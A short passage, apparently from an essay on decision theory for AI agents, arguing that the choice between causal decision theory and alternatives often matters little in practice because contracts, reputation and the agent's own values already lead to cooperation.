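But the choice of theory may not often matter, even though people can predict programs. Most forecasts of a program's behavior lead to ordinary decisions, such as whether to buy it, and many of the remaining problems disappear once there is a contract or a reputation to protect. Schwarz's supporters can argue that people already care about fairness and keeping their word, so they cooperate in many of these cases without a new decision theory. Developers could try to give an agent similar values, as Schwarz suggests. To estimate how much the choice matters for a particular agent, a developer can list the situations in which someone will act on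 a forecast of its behavior. The developer can then remove those in which CDT would lead to the same act anyway because of contracts, repeated dealings or the agent's own values.
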